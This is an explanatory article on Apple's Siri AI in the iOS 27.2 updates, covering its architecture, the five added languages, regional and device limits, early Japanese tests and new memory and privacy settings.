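# Siri AI in iOS 27.2: the Five New Languages, the Limits and the Languages Still to Come

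## What Siri AI is and how it handles a request

On October 26, 2026, Apple released software updates that extended Siri AI, its rebuilt voice assistant, from English to French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish. AppleInsider reported in *Siri AI expands to five more languages* (2026) that speakers of those languages can now ask Siri AI to find their personal information and carry out multi-step tasks, though not on an iPhone, iPad or Apple Watch in the European Union.

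Siri AI is Apple's new assistant. It runs on the Apple Intelligence models and replaces the older Siri only where the device, region and language all allow it. The older Siri has been on the iPhone since 2011 and mostly recognises a set range of commands, such as starting a timer, calling a contact or playing a song. In *Apple’s New Siri AI Is Ready to Get Personal*, an article the University of Georgia reposted, Avi Greengart, an analyst at the advisory firm Techsponential, called it "relatively programmatic and limited" compared with newer assistants. Apple Intelligence is the company's name for the AI features across all its operating systems. Those that Apple (2026) presented in June include widening a photo past its original edges, sorting browser tabs by topic and generating images from a description. Apple Intelligence works in 16 languages and Siri AI so far in six, so a Mac set to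 German can edit photos with Apple's newest models but still has the older Siri.

In June 2024, at its annual developer conference, WWDC, Apple first promised a Siri that would understand the user's own context, but then delayed it repeatedly. In May 2026 the company agreed to pay $250 million to settle a US class action over the late launch, and lawyers expect claimants to receive at least $61 per eligible iPhone, according to MacRumors. Apple announced Siri AI on June 8, 2026, and developers could test it the same day. By then, Apple's rivals had moved on to agents, programs that write code and operate other software with little supervision, as Axios observed in *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* (2026). The public got Siri AI on September 14, as a beta and in English only, on the schedule 9to5Mac had reported.

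### What it can do

Siri AI differs from a chatbot on a website mainly in its use of *personal context*, which lets it find and use information in the user's own messages, emails, photos and other data. Apple (2026) gave the examples of a restaurant that a friend recommended in a text and a hotel confirmation number in an old email, neither of which a web search could find.

*Onscreen awareness* lets Siri AI answer questions about whatever is on the screen, or act on it. It understands words like "this" and "here" in context, so a user looking at an address can ask for directions "here". Siri AI can also take actions inside apps, such as drafting an email, moving a meeting or sharing a set of photos. It can look things up on the web too, which the older Siri did poorly. *WWDC 2026* (Creative Strategies, 2026) notes that web questions go through Apple's server system, Private Cloud Compute.

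These abilities are more useful together. In one of Apple's examples, a user receives a text about a potluck dinner, asks Siri what to bring, talks over some ideas with it, and has it add a recipe to the Notes app. Siri has to use what is on the screen, draw on general knowledge, and act in a second app.

Siri also has a separate app, which saves past conversations and syncs them between devices through iCloud, Apple's online storage service. A user can start a conversation on a Mac and continue it on an iPhone.

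### From an email to a text message

Suppose a user says, "When does my flight on Friday leave? Text the time to Maya." Apple has documented the components that handle such a request but has not published a full trace of one, so the order of the middle steps below is partly inference.

Apple demonstrated the overall pattern in its *Platforms State of the Union* (2026), a yearly technical presentation for developers. An engineer asked Siri who was coming to an origami evening and what one guest, Richard, would bring. Siri found both answers in the messages of a sample app (Richard was thinking of pizza). The engineer then told Siri to text Richard and ask for a vegetarian pizza. Siri asked whether to send the message, and sent it after the engineer said yes.

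The *system orchestrator*, a part of the operating system, determines which abilities a request needs and passes results from one to the next. The flight request needs a search and then an action.

The orchestrator searches the index behind Spotlight, Apple's built-in search tool. This index is *semantic*, which means it matches by meaning as well as by exact words, so it can find the airline's email even if the email says "departure 14:05" and never uses the word "leave". *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas* (2026), an Apple session for developers, gives the example of a request for messages about movies, which brings up messages that mention film titles. The index holds content from Apple's own apps and from any other app whose developer contributes to it. Developers contribute *entities*, which are structured records such as a message, a contact or a calendar event, with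 labelled properties like a date or a sender. An app whose data is too large for the index, or is stored on a remote server, can run the search itself, but that search won't match by meaning.

Next a language model has to read the email, pick out the departure time, and work out that "the time" in the second sentence refers to the answer to the first. Apple runs several models, some on the device and some on servers, and its technical account of them gives no rule for choosing between them. Apple does reserve the largest for "agentic tool use and complex reasoning", and a search followed by a message is a simple case of tool use. The amount of text may also matter. In a question session with developers, Apple (2026) said the on-device model can take in 4,096 tokens at once, or around 3,000 English words, and the server model 32,000 tokens. One booking email fits easily within the smaller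 limit, but a year of correspondence does not. These limits apply to the models as other companies' apps use them, and Siri's own may differ. Simple requests probably often stay on the device, while harder ones go to a server.

A request that leaves the phone goes to Private Cloud Compute, a system Apple introduced in *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) to run larger models while preserving the phone's privacy. The Spotlight index stays on the device. But Apple says it neither stores nor can read the personal data in these requests, which implies that some is sent, in this case perhaps the text of the airline's email. The design requires that a server use the data only to answer the request and keep nothing afterwards. Nobody, including Apple's administrators, may have privileged access while the server is running, and an attacker must not be able to single out one user's traffic. The system must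 enforce these rules by technical means, and outside researchers must be able to check that it does. Apple gave them inspection tools and some of the source code in October 2024.

Once it has the departure time, the orchestrator checks the *App Toolbox*, an on-device catalogue of what the installed apps can do. The entries come from *App Intents*, the programming framework that apps use to make their content and actions available to Siri. For common actions, Apple has defined a standard form, which it calls a *schema*. The schema for sending a message has slots for the recipient and the content. Siri matches "Maya" to an entry in the contacts, puts the departure time in the content slot, and asks the user for anything missing. It then asks the user to confirm and passes the completed form to the messaging app, whose own code sends the text and returns the result to Siri.

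The model fills in a form and ordinary software carries out the action, so the model never taps buttons on the screen as some AI agents do. This makes the result fairly predictable, but it also limits Siri to apps whose developers have done the work to support it and to jobs for which Apple has written a form. In the question session, one developer complained that there was no schema for finance, and another asked why Apple had not used skills described in plain text, a looser approach that other AI companies take. Apple's engineers answered that they had deliberately given up some flexibility for consistency and privacy. For the same reason, apps cannot trigger each other's actions directly, and everything passes through the orchestrator.

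Onscreen awareness uses the same mechanism. Developers label each item on the screen with the entity it represents, so the model can match "forward the last one" to a particular message without inferring it from an image of the screen.

### What "Gemini-powered" means

Press coverage often calls Siri AI "Gemini-powered", after Google's family of AI models. The phrase is half right.

In a joint statement on January 12, 2026, Google (2026) and Apple announced a multi-year collaboration in which the next Apple Foundation Models, the models behind Apple Intelligence and Siri AI, would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". Apple's wording in June was slightly less direct. Its press release described the models as "custom-built in collaboration with Google and its Gemini models", and its engineers told developers that Apple had created the five models by "leveraging the technologies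 behind" Gemini and had then adapted them to its own devices and servers.

| Model | Where it runs | What Apple uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device | General tasks; 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On Apple's most capable devices | Expressive voices and more accurate dictation; 20 billion parameters |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Private Cloud Compute, on Apple's chips | Most server work |
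| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Private Cloud Compute, on Apple's chips | Making and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Private Cloud Compute, on NVIDIA chips in Google Cloud | Agentic tool use and complex reasoning |

The second of these shows how much engineering Apple did. A model of 20 billion parameters is too big for a phone's working memory, so Apple keeps the whole model in flash storage, alongside photos and apps, and loads only the portion each prompt needs, between 1 and 4 billion parameters at a time. Models of this type normally select a new portion for every token, but flash storage is too slow for that. Apple's version selects a portion at the start of a prompt and updates it occasionally while generating the answer. Apple's researchers developed this technique, called Instruction-Following Pruning.

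It is harder to tell how much of Gemini is in the models. All five began from what Apple calls a common initial foundation, and Apple trained them on TPUs, a type of chip that Google designs. Apple does not specify in its technical account whether that foundation was a Gemini model that Apple trained further, or whether Apple's models learned from text that Gemini produced. MacStories, in *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced*, took the cloud models to be Apple's own, trained on proprietary data and then refined with data from Google's frontier models. That reading fits the June wording well, but it fits January's "based on" less well.

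Apple has made clear that a user's request either stays on the device or goes to Private Cloud Compute, not to Google's Gemini service. However, part of Private Cloud Compute is now in Google's data centres. Until this year the system ran only on Apple's own hardware. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, which its security engineers published on June 8, announced the first extension to another company's hardware. Apple's own servers remain in use, so InfoQ (2026) described the change as an expansion rather than a migration.

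Google supplies the buildings, the machines and a security chip called Titan, but Apple controls the software, and an iPhone will not trust any server software that Apple has not cryptographically approved. NVIDIA, which makes the processors, described the check behind this, in which the hardware must prove that it is genuine and has not been tampered with before any sensitive data is sent to the server. Apple also keeps an append-only, cryptographically verifiable ledger of all the Google hardware in the system, to make it harder to tamper with the machines before they enter service.

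These are the companies' own descriptions, and Apple conceded in June that the Google part would get its full protections only gradually, over a summer preview. Apple also promised to publish the software for inspection and to give researchers access to live servers. Such inspection would be a stronger safeguard than a privacy policy, but only if people carry it out.

### What a new language requires

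Siri AI started with one language, although the models already handle 16. Apple has not directly explained why, but its documents show that the reason is not that the models cannot read and write the other languages.

Apple's graders compared the main server model with its 2025 predecessor on text in about 25 languages, including ten that are not on the Apple Intelligence list, such as Arabic, Hindi and Polish. They preferred the new model on 64.7 percent of prompts and the old one on 8.7 percent, and Apple reported a similar lead in every group of languages. These results show only improvement over Apple's earlier model, and a model can beat its predecessor in Danish and still write poor Danish. Even so, the basic ability clearly extends well beyond six languages. The previous generation was also multilingual, as Apple's technical report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025)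 describes.

Developers do not need to rebuild their apps either. A schema has the same slots in any language, and Apple's developer guide *What's new in iOS 27* says existing actions will work in new languages and regional dialects with no change to an app's code. The developer of a messaging app, for example, does not have to list the ways a Korean speaker might ask to send a text.

Apple documents some work that it has to repeat for each language. It trains the models further on safe behaviour in several languages, runs separate *guardrail* models (filters that catch harmful content) for particular languages, and has native speakers help refine the prompts its testers use to provoke bad answers. It also clears features one at a time. For example, the one-tap suggestions in Mail and Messages work only in English, although Apple Intelligence as a whole supports other languages. Siri AI,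 a much larger feature, likewise has its own list of languages.

The rest comes from general knowledge of how speech systems work, and Apple has not described it for Siri AI in particular.

Speech recognition has to work across accents and in noisy places such as traffic and kitchens, and it has to cope with speakers who drop an English film title or a foreign surname into a Japanese sentence. A single language usually has several varieties. Siri AI's English covers eight countries, from India to Ireland, and Portuguese sounds very different in Lisbon and São Paulo. The assistant also needs a voice that reads prices, abbreviations and street names in the local way and puts the stress where a native speaker would. Human listeners rated Apple's newest voice 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.87 for the existing one. On conversational text, the scores were 4.24 and 3.82. Apple did not break down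 either result by language.

Names and dates are short but can be hard to interpret. In Spanish, *mañana* means both "tomorrow" and "morning". In French, *jeudi en huit*, literally "Thursday in eight", means a week after the coming Thursday. Korean attaches the word for "to" directly to the message recipient's name, so the software has to detach it before looking up the contact. The Japanese given name 裕子 may be Yūko or Hiroko, and the written form doesn't show which. The software has to deal with nearly all of this to handle the flight request, but none of it to display a translated menu.

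Mistakes here are also more serious than in a chatbot. An awkward sentence is a small annoyance, but a departure time that is off by a day or a text sent to the wrong Maya does real harm, and the confirmation step helps only if the user notices the error. Apple advises developers to test an action first without Siri, then in its Shortcuts and Spotlight tools, and finally as a spoken request from beginning to end. A new language mainly requires repeating that last stage.

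## The five languages added on October 26, 2026

### From promise to release

Apple promised the five languages on September 9, 2026, at the event where it presented the iPhone 18 Pro and the folding iPhone Duo. Lilian Rincon, Apple's vice president of AI product marketing, said English would come out with iOS 27 on September 14, and French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish would follow in October, 9to5Mac reported. Apple already planned to release the October versions as betas, according to CoRRiENTE's *AppleのAIエージェント「Siri AI」日本語β版は10月から。利用回数に制限、将来は有料で拡張へ* (2026).

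Until then, Apple had been testing Siri AI in English, as Bonifacic noted in *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish* (2026). A week later, on September 16, Apple gave developers the first test version of iOS 27.2, which already included all five languages. The English release had come out two days earlier. In *iOS 27.2 expands Siri AI to these new languages*, Christoffel (2026) called the move surprising because there had been no iOS 27.1. *iOS 27.2の新機能* (AIUU, 2026), a guide for Japanese iPhone owners, explained that Apple had used that number for an iPhone Duo-only version.

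Apple released the third test version on October 6. By October 19 it had reached the release candidate, the version a company ships unless someone finds a serious fault. Apple released the finished software to the public on October 26, which was early morning on October 27 in Japan.

Outside testers therefore had 40 days with the new languages, compared with 98 days for English, from June 8 to September 14. This gave them less time to find faults specific to Korean or Portuguese, although Apple may have tested the five languages internally for much longer. By September, the English test had already covered the parts of Siri AI that do not depend on language.

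Apple doesn't release every feature it tests in a beta. The first iOS 27.2 beta included the five new languages and a redesigned Health app. Apple held the redesign back from the finished update but released the languages on October 26, five days before the end of the month.

### What Apple announced

In its announcement, "Siri AI is available in more languages starting today", Apple names the five languages, describes the assistant's main abilities in general terms, and says four more languages will come by the end of the year. It then lists conditions on region, age and daily use. MacDailyNews' *Apple's Siri AI now speaks French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, and Spanish* (2026) reproduces the text.

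Apple does not explain why it chose these five languages or give any measure of how well Siri AI handles each one. It gives a general warning that some features may not be available in all regions or languages, but it does not describe any differences between the five.

Apple tailored some of its examples to Japan. In those that AIUU collected from Apple's announcement, Siri AI finds a friend's plan for a barbecue in the park among the user's messages and puts the ingredients the user has to bring into Reminders. It also gives directions to the next meeting through Yahoo!乗換案内, a popular Japanese route planner, and answers questions about a hiking trail in Hakone that a friend recommended. Apple chose these examples to show the product at its best, but the route planner at least suggests that the Japanese version works with apps other than Apple's own.

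Siri AI still carries the beta label in all six languages, including English. The label means that Apple considers the feature unfinished, although it is part of finished software and anyone with a suitable device can switch it on. The betas of iOS 27.2, by contrast, were test software that people installed at their own risk before October 26. The announcement gives no date for the end of Siri AI's beta and no standard that a language must meet first. The five new languages officially have the same status as English, though they may work less well in practice.

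### Who gained access

Apple limits access to Siri AI by language and region. In its English announcement, Apple excludes only the EU by name, and there only on the iPhone, iPad and Apple Watch. The Japanese release notes, reprinted in SoftAntenna's *iOS 27.2配信開始 Siri AIが日本語を含む新言語に対応* (2026), also exclude mainland China. Elsewhere, a suitable device set to one of the six languages should get Siri AI.

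It is less clear which regional varieties of the new languages Siri AI supports. Apple lists the countries whose English it supports, but for French, Portuguese and Spanish the announcement gives only the language name. This could mean that Siri AI fully supports every variety, or that it supports only one and speakers of the others have to make do with it. The difference matters for a voice assistant because the same request can mean different things in different varieties.

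**French.** The largest groups of French speakers in the EU are in France and Belgium, so the main places to gain are Canada, Switzerland and the French-speaking countries of Africa. Blake (2026), in *Siri AI Now Works in French and Four More Languages*, found no mention of Canadian French or any Canadian province, and the Canadian edition of the announcement has no local note either. Blake still treated the update as the important one for Canadians who use their iPhones in French, and Apple's conditions don't exclude them. It is unclear how well Siri AI handles their French. In Quebec, *dîner* is usually the midday meal, but in Paris it is the evening meal, so an assistant that follows only Parisian usage could schedule a Montreal lunch for eight in the evening. Swiss speakers have the same problem with meals, and many of them also say *septante* for seventy, where the French say *soixante-dix*.

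**Japanese.** This is the simplest case, with one country and one standard language. Japan is among the few large markets where the iPhone is the leading phone, so many people gained access at once. Regional dialects exist, but politeness matters more because Japanese verbs change with the relationship between writer and reader. A message to a manager in the tone used with a brother would be embarrassing. Apple describes a partial solution in the Japanese release notes. When Siri AI helps write a message or an email, it looks at the wording and punctuation the user has used with that person before, so it has little to work from with a new contact.

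**Korean.** South Korea is the main market for this language. Korean also marks politeness in the verb, with more levels than most European languages have, and the same technique could presumably help. People from Busan and the surrounding region have a noticeably different accent from people in Seoul. Apple hasn't broken down its speech recognition results by accent.

**Portuguese.** This is mostly a Brazilian release, because Brazil has more than 200 million people, while Portugal has about 11 million and falls under the EU exclusion. Angola and Mozambique also benefit, though their written standard is closer to Portugal's. Brazilian and European Portuguese differ in everyday nouns as well as in sound. A train is a *comboio* in Lisbon and a *trem* in São Paulo, where *comboio* means a convoy. If Siri AI recognizes only the Brazilian form, a user in Luanda who asks about the next *comboio*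 may get an odd answer. A Mac user in Portugal would have the same problem, because the EU exclusion does not cover the Mac.

**Spanish.** Of the five languages, Spanish probably brings Siri AI to the most countries. Mexico, Colombia, Argentina and most of the rest of Latin America are outside the EU, and more than 40 million people in the United States speak Spanish at home. Many of those Americans also speak English and could have used Siri AI since September. Varieties of Spanish differ in the verb forms people use for commands. To ask for an alarm, a speaker in Madrid or Mexico City says *pon una alarma*, and one in Buenos Aires says *poné una alarma*. Modern speech recognition can learn both fairly easily if its training data includes both.

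### Switching it on

AIUU describes four steps for setting up Siri AI in Japanese. The user installs iOS 27.2 from Software Update in Settings, then checks that the device and Siri are both set to Japanese. Next, the user turns on Siri AI, either from the prompt that appears after the update or in the Siri section of Settings. The phone then downloads an update to Siri and shows a notification when it is ready. AIUU's steps include no waiting list. The download took about two minutes in a test by SBAPP, a Japanese site, which AIUU drew on.

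The second step is the most likely to cause trouble. Apple Intelligence requires both language settings to be on its list, so people who deliberately set a different language to keep it switched off have to change the setting back. The requirement is also awkward for bilingual users. A Canadian who keeps the phone in English but wants to talk to Siri in French will probably have to switch the whole phone to French. Blake ended by asking readers whether they would do this.

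Siri AI may work less well on the first day. In SBAPP's test, the phone kept showing a message that it was optimising Search and Siri after the download had finished, and AIUU warns that photos and notes can be hard to find during this time. This is probably because the phone is still building the index from which Siri AI draws personal information. Ishino (2026), in *進化した「Siri AI」で感じた、iPhoneの操作を一変させる実力 「AI出遅れ」の汚名返上なるか*, reported that iOS had already prepared this index and that Siri AI was usable as soon as it was turned on. Both accounts could be true if the assistant answers immediately but cannot yet find everything. If it fails to find an old hotel booking in the first hour, the cause may be the unfinished index rather than its Japanese, and the same request may work later.

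### What still works only in English

Siri AI's core abilities extend beyond English. The Japanese release notes cover personal context, onscreen awareness, actions in apps and general knowledge, as well as the separate Siri app, questions about the camera view, and help with writing.

The clearest exception is Suggestions, the one-tap prompts in Messages and Mail that can, for example, add a dinner to the calendar. Apple has labelled the feature "Available in English" on its website, but it is hard to establish whether the label still holds after the 27.2 updates. SoftAntenna's introduction for Japanese readers presents such suggestions in Messages as new in the update, yet the Japanese notes that the site reprints underneath do not list them. The notes do list Smart Reply, a feature easily confused with Suggestions, which proposes the text of an answer but does not add events to the calendar.

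Suggestions may be missing from the notes because it is still English-only, but the omission is weak evidence of that. AIUU found that the Japanese iPhone notes also omit a new setting for keeping Siri out of chosen apps, although Japanese coverage of the iPad update describes it. Apple may just have left Suggestions out of the notes too. Until Apple lists it under another language, users in Seoul or São Paulo can't assume they will have it.

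### First tests in Japanese

Two people who tried the Japanese version before its release described their requests in some detail. Two accounts are far too few to judge its quality, especially since both testers chose their own tasks and neither ran the same requests in English for comparison. Their results are also not evidence of how well Siri AI works in Korean, Canadian French or Latin American Spanish.

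Ishino, a mobile phone columnist for the Japanese site ITmedia Mobile, used the public test version shortly before October 26. He told Siri to message his child about having done today's homework, in words that could equally have meant "I've done it" or "Have you done it?". Spoken Japanese often marks such a question only with a rising tone, which disappears when the words are part of a longer command. Siri identified the child from Ishino's contacts and sent the message as a question.

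Ishino then asked Siri to tell "Tanaka-san" on Facebook Messenger that he was writing his article on Siri AI. Tanaka is one of the most common surnames in Japan, and Ishino had about nine Facebook contacts with that name. Siri picked the right one, his editor. Ishino suspected that Siri favors people the user messages often. If so, it should do well with colleagues and close friends but less well with contacts the user rarely messages, where a mistake is also harder to notice.

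According to AIUU, Siri AI also showed Ishino the next day's appointments with a route to them, and it entered more than 30 events in the calendar from a photograph of a printed schedule. ITmedia Mobile's summary of the column mentions slow responses and apps that do not work with Siri AI.

The other tester, LUCA (2026), in *iOS 27.2βで検証*, used earlier versions meant for developers. LUCA found a weather app awkward to use with VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader for blind and partially sighted people, so asked Siri to look up the week's forecast and put it in a note. The note listed the weather, the high and the low for each day. LUCA found that this took almost no time, whereas Ishino complained about speed. The tasks and the software versions differed, though, and neither tester published timings.

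LUCA also had Siri copy the text from the latest screenshot into an email "to myself". Siri asked which of several addresses to use, wrote the email and asked whether to send it. When told not to send it yet, Siri saved a draft. Siri also turned a photograph of two cats into a Halloween illustration and accepted several rounds of corrections. However, judging by the description on LUCA's page, the lettering had a stray hash sign before "Happy Halloween!", and both cats had green eyes, although LUCA wanted a greenish yellow for one of them.

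The outright failures involved apps from other companies. LUCA asked Siri for a picture of a teddy bear with the word ありがとう ("thank you") on it, to be sent through LINE, the messaging app that most of Japan uses. Siri asked for a recipient but did not recognise Keepメモ, LINE's name for a chat with oneself. When LUCA named an ordinary account, Siri wrongly replied that LINE was not installed. LUCA also asked Siri to search for a hashtag on X, and Siri announced the search but did nothing. When LUCA asked for the results, Siri offered web pages about a Swedish clothing brand and internet telephony.

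Siri could read from the same two apps, and could translate a LINE chat or a post on X that was open on the screen. LUCA concluded that the third test version could take text from other companies' apps but could not act in them. It could not tell whether this was a fault or work that Apple had not finished. Ishino's message to his editor went out through Messenger, so the limit either ended before the release or never applied to every app.

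The trouble may have had little to do with Japanese. By November 3, Apple had let all developers make their apps controllable by Siri AI, but only as a preview in test software, with a public release expected some months later, according to ITmedia NEWS's *Apple、刷新版「Siri AI」を全開発者に開放 アプリ連携で予約や注文などの操作が可能に* (2026). Siri AI therefore probably still couldn't control many apps in October in any language. LINE is still puzzling, because ITmedia Mobile had reported in September that it was on the list of supported apps.

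## Other Siri changes in the 27.2 updates

The October 26 updates also changed Siri AI for people who had been using it in English since September. It can now draw on earlier conversations and more kinds of personal data, and a new setting controls which apps it can look into. Messages gained one-tap suggestions, a separate feature that much of the press listed with the Siri changes.

The clearest account of the changes is in Apple's English release notes for the Mac, reprinted in SoftAntenna's *macOS Golden Gate 27.2公開。Siri AIの強化と言語対応拡大が中心の大型アップデート* (2026). Siri AI was new to Japanese users, so Apple's Japanese iPhone notes introduce the whole assistant and omit most of what had changed since September. SoftAntenna's own article on the iPhone and iPad covers those changes and matches the Mac notes. The memory, the extra data and the app setting therefore reached the iPhone, iPad and Mac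 together.

### Memory of earlier conversations

Before 27.2, Siri AI saved old conversations mainly for the user to look back at. To get the name of a restaurant Siri had suggested a week earlier, the user had to open the Siri app and find the conversation. With 27.2, the user can ask Siri. Apple gives this example in the Mac notes, and MacRumors' *iOS 27.2 Features* (2026) gives it for the iPhone.

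Apple does not explain in the notes how the memory works. Siri AI may search the saved conversations when a question refers to one, much as it searches emails, or it may record useful facts after each conversation and supply them to the model later, as some chatbots do. The restaurant example suggests a search, but Apple writes that Siri AI can "retain useful context from previous Siri interactions", which sounds more like stored facts.

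The difference would matter to someone who deletes a conversation, because a search could no longer find it but a stored note might survive. If a user once asked for recipes without nuts because a guest had an allergy, a stored note of that could affect recipe suggestions for months after the visit. But stored notes would save a user who has the allergy from mentioning it every time. In Apple's example, the user asks about the past directly, so it isn't evidence that Siri AI applies old information unprompted.

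Recall also preserves mistakes. If Siri recommended a restaurant that had already closed, it may repeat the name a week later without checking again.

### More personal data to search

Apple lists three new sources of personal context in the Mac notes: photos attached to messages, the people invited to calendar events, and voicemails. TechRadar's *7 of the biggest iOS 27.2 upgrades* names the same three for the iPhone. Apple also promises better results from Safari's browsing history and Reading List, where users save articles for later. The word "better" suggests that Siri AI could already search both.

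With the list of attendees, Siri can now correctly answer "When am I meeting Priya?" even if the calendar event is titled only "Budget". Photos in messages matter because people often photograph information instead of typing it, such as a Wi-Fi password on a café wall or a child's football fixtures. Instead of playing a voicemail from the garage, a user can ask Siri what time the garage said the car would be ready.

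Siri AI probably searches pictures and recordings as text. iPhones could already recognise words in photos and transcribe voicemails, and the results could go into the same index as emails and messages. If so, any errors in a transcript would carry over into Siri AI's answers. A phone number read out quickly on a bad line is easy to mistranscribe and is also the detail a user is most likely to ask for, so playing the recording before calling back would be sensible.

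All these sources belong to Apple's own apps. In Engadget's *iOS 27 preview*, the reviewer, who mainly used Gmail for email, had to use Apple's Mail app before Siri could find messages about deliveries. The new sources in 27.2 don't remove that limitation. A person who makes plans in WhatsApp and gets email in the Gmail app will gain much less than one who uses Messages and Mail. Apple's preview that lets all developers connect their apps to Siri AI came in later test software, not in 27.2.

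### Choosing which apps Siri can use

The 27.2 updates add a setting called Excluded Apps, where users choose which apps Siri, Search and suggestions can access. Someone with a private diary app can now keep all three out of it in one place. Engadget noted that users could already block apps before the September release, but they have more reason to do so as Siri AI searches more data.

Apple describes the choice as applying to whole apps, not individual conversations or files. A user who excludes Messages to protect one sensitive conversation would therefore also lose Siri's access to restaurant tips and flight times in all the others. It is unclear from the notes whether a user can hide an app from Siri and still find its contents through Search.

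Because of the new memory, excluding Messages may not stop Siri AI from recalling a text message it has already quoted. The quotation is part of a saved Siri conversation, so a cautious user may want to delete that conversation as well.

### Writing and copying

*Write with Siri* drafts text and edits or comments on what the user has written, almost anywhere they can type. On the Mac, users can now open it from a new formatting bar while writing an email. *iPadOS 27.2 Release Notes* (Levytam, 2026) also lists new ways to open it on the iPad. These changes make the tool easier to find but do not affect what it can write.

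SoftAntenna reports that users can also select and copy just part of an answer on the iPhone and iPad. This is useful when they need only an address or phone number from a long reply.

### Apple Watch and Vision Pro

The Apple Watch got the memory and the wider personal context along with the new languages. It also got faster replies (Levytam, 2026, *Apple Releases watchOS 27.2 With Siri AI Improvements and Faster Responses*; Chawake, 2026, *watchOS 27.2 makes Siri AI faster and smarter on Apple Watch*). Apple doesn't list faster replies among the Siri AI changes in the Mac notes or the Japanese iPhone notes, so this change probably won't help iPhone owners who find Siri AI slow.

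Speed matters more on a watch than on a phone, because the user has to hold up an arm while waiting. The memory is also more useful on a watch, because few people would want to scroll through last week's conversation on such a small screen, and they can ask about it in one sentence instead.

Reports on the update for the Vision Pro, Apple's headset, conflict. AppleInsider's *Bug fixes and performance improvements are all you'll find in visionOS 27.2* (2026) calls the changes minor and mostly related to those in Apple's other systems. Levytam's *visionOS 27.2 Release Notes* (2026) lists controls for Siri AI, more languages, watermarks for AI-generated images and an accessibility change in FaceTime, Apple's video-calling app. Levytam's list is the better guide because it follows Apple's own notes, and AppleInsider's headline goes too far. But AppleInsider has a point about the overlap with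 other systems, since the Mac received the same languages, watermarks and FaceTime change. The controls are probably the Excluded Apps setting. It is unclear whether Siri AI on the headset can also recall earlier conversations.

### Suggestions in Messages

Apple announced Suggestions in June as part of iOS 27, but removed it from the test version before the September release. *iOS 27.2 adds new Messages feature that’s already a favorite* (Christoffel, 2026) reported that it returned in 27.2. Christoffel had used it over the summer and liked it partly because it "didn’t feel like AI at all". Apple calls it "Suggestions in Messages", while *Everything new in iOS 27.2* (Pandey, 2026) calls it "Suggested Actions in Messages".

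The feature looks for plans and tasks in a conversation and offers a matching action in another app. Van Genabith (2026) explains in *macOS Golden Gate 27.2 ist da* that this saves the user from copying the details by hand. It can offer to create a calendar entry, a reminder or a note. Tom's Guide's *The hidden iOS 27.2 upgrade that turns messages into one-tap actions* also mentions parcel tracking numbers.

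Suggestions is part of Apple Intelligence, not Siri AI. Apple's Mac notes have a "Siri AI" section but list Suggestions under "Other", next to changes in Photos and Podcasts. The June description that Christoffel quotes comes from a press release about Apple Intelligence in everyday apps, and Tom's Guide also attributes the feature to Apple Intelligence.

This could matter in the European Union, where Apple withholds Siri AI from the iPhone but offers Apple Intelligence. Someone in Dublin with a suitable iPhone set to English may therefore get Suggestions without Siri AI, although the release notes do not make this clear.

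Arranging a dinner could involve both features. Suppose that last week a user asked Siri for Vietnamese restaurants near the office, and Siri named three. Today the user says, "What was the second restaurant you recommended last week? Ask Maya if she can go there on Friday." The exchange would probably go like this:

1. Siri AI works out that "you recommended last week" refers to an earlier conversation and not to an email or a web page.
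2. It finds that conversation, picks out the second restaurant and tells the user its name.
3. It writes a message to Maya with the restaurant and the day, and asks the user whether to send it.
4. The user says yes, and the Messages app sends the text.
5. Maya replies, "Great, 7 o'clock?"
6. Messages recognises a plan and offers to add the dinner to the calendar. The user taps the suggestion.

Siri AI handles the first three steps and hands the message over in the fourth. Suggestions handles the last step without a request from the user. Before 27.2, the user would have had to look up the restaurant in the Siri app, then either add the dinner to the calendar by hand or ask Siri to do it.

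The last step is harder than it looks because the software has to combine the day in the user's message with the time in Maya's. Maya has also only proposed seven o'clock, so the calendar may be wrong if the user taps the suggestion and then replies that eight would be better.

Suggestions may still be English-only. Under "Other", the English release notes for the Mac and the Japanese notes for the iPhone both list shared photo albums, image watermarks and podcasts in the same order, but the English list begins with Suggestions and the Japanese list with Smart Reply. Apple seems to have replaced one item with the other deliberately, probably because Suggestions does not yet work in Japanese. This is not proof, however, because the two sets of notes cover different devices.

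### Changes outside Siri

Apart from Siri, the main additions on the iPhone are separate Apple TV profiles for household members and Dual Capture in group FaceTime calls, which uses the front and rear cameras at once. The finished update does not include the redesigned Health app, although *iOS 27.2 now available* (Miller, 2026) lists it in its summary, probably because the first test version had it.

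Apple also mentions bug fixes but, as van Genabith points out, does not list every change. A user who ran into a fault in Siri AI in September may therefore have to repeat the request to find out whether 27.2 fixed it.

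## Supported devices, age limit and daily usage limits

The changes in 27.2 apply only to devices that can run Apple Intelligence. A phone that can't run it may still install the update and show its menus in Japanese or Spanish, but it will use the older Siri. Apple also sets a minimum age for Siri AI and limits how many requests users can send to its servers.

### Which devices can run Siri AI

Apple's list of supported devices for Apple Intelligence also applies to Siri AI. The last column shows which of these devices also run a larger on-device model.

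| Device | Can run Siri AI | Also runs the larger on-device model |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone | 15 Pro, 15 Pro Max, all iPhone 16 models and later, iPhone Air, iPhone Duo | 17 Pro models and their successors, iPhone Air, iPhone Duo |
| iPad | iPad mini (A17 Pro or A20 Pro), any iPad with an M1 chip or later | M4 or later with at least 12 GB of memory |
| Mac | M1 or later, MacBook Neo (A18 Pro) | M3 or later with at least 12 GB of memory |
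| Apple Watch | Series 9 or later, Ultra 2 or later, SE 3, each with a suitable iPhone | None |
| Vision Pro | All models | M5 model |

Press lists differ slightly from this one, mostly because they are older. MacRumors' *Apple Says New Siri is Compatible With These iPhones, iPads, and Macs* (2026) dates from June and lacks the iPhone Duo, which Apple had not yet announced. BGR's *Every Apple Device Compatible With Siri AI* and MacTrast's *Apple’s New Siri AI is Compatible With These iPhones, iPads, and Macs* both start their Apple Watch lists at Series 10, but Apple's own page lists Series 9 as supported too.

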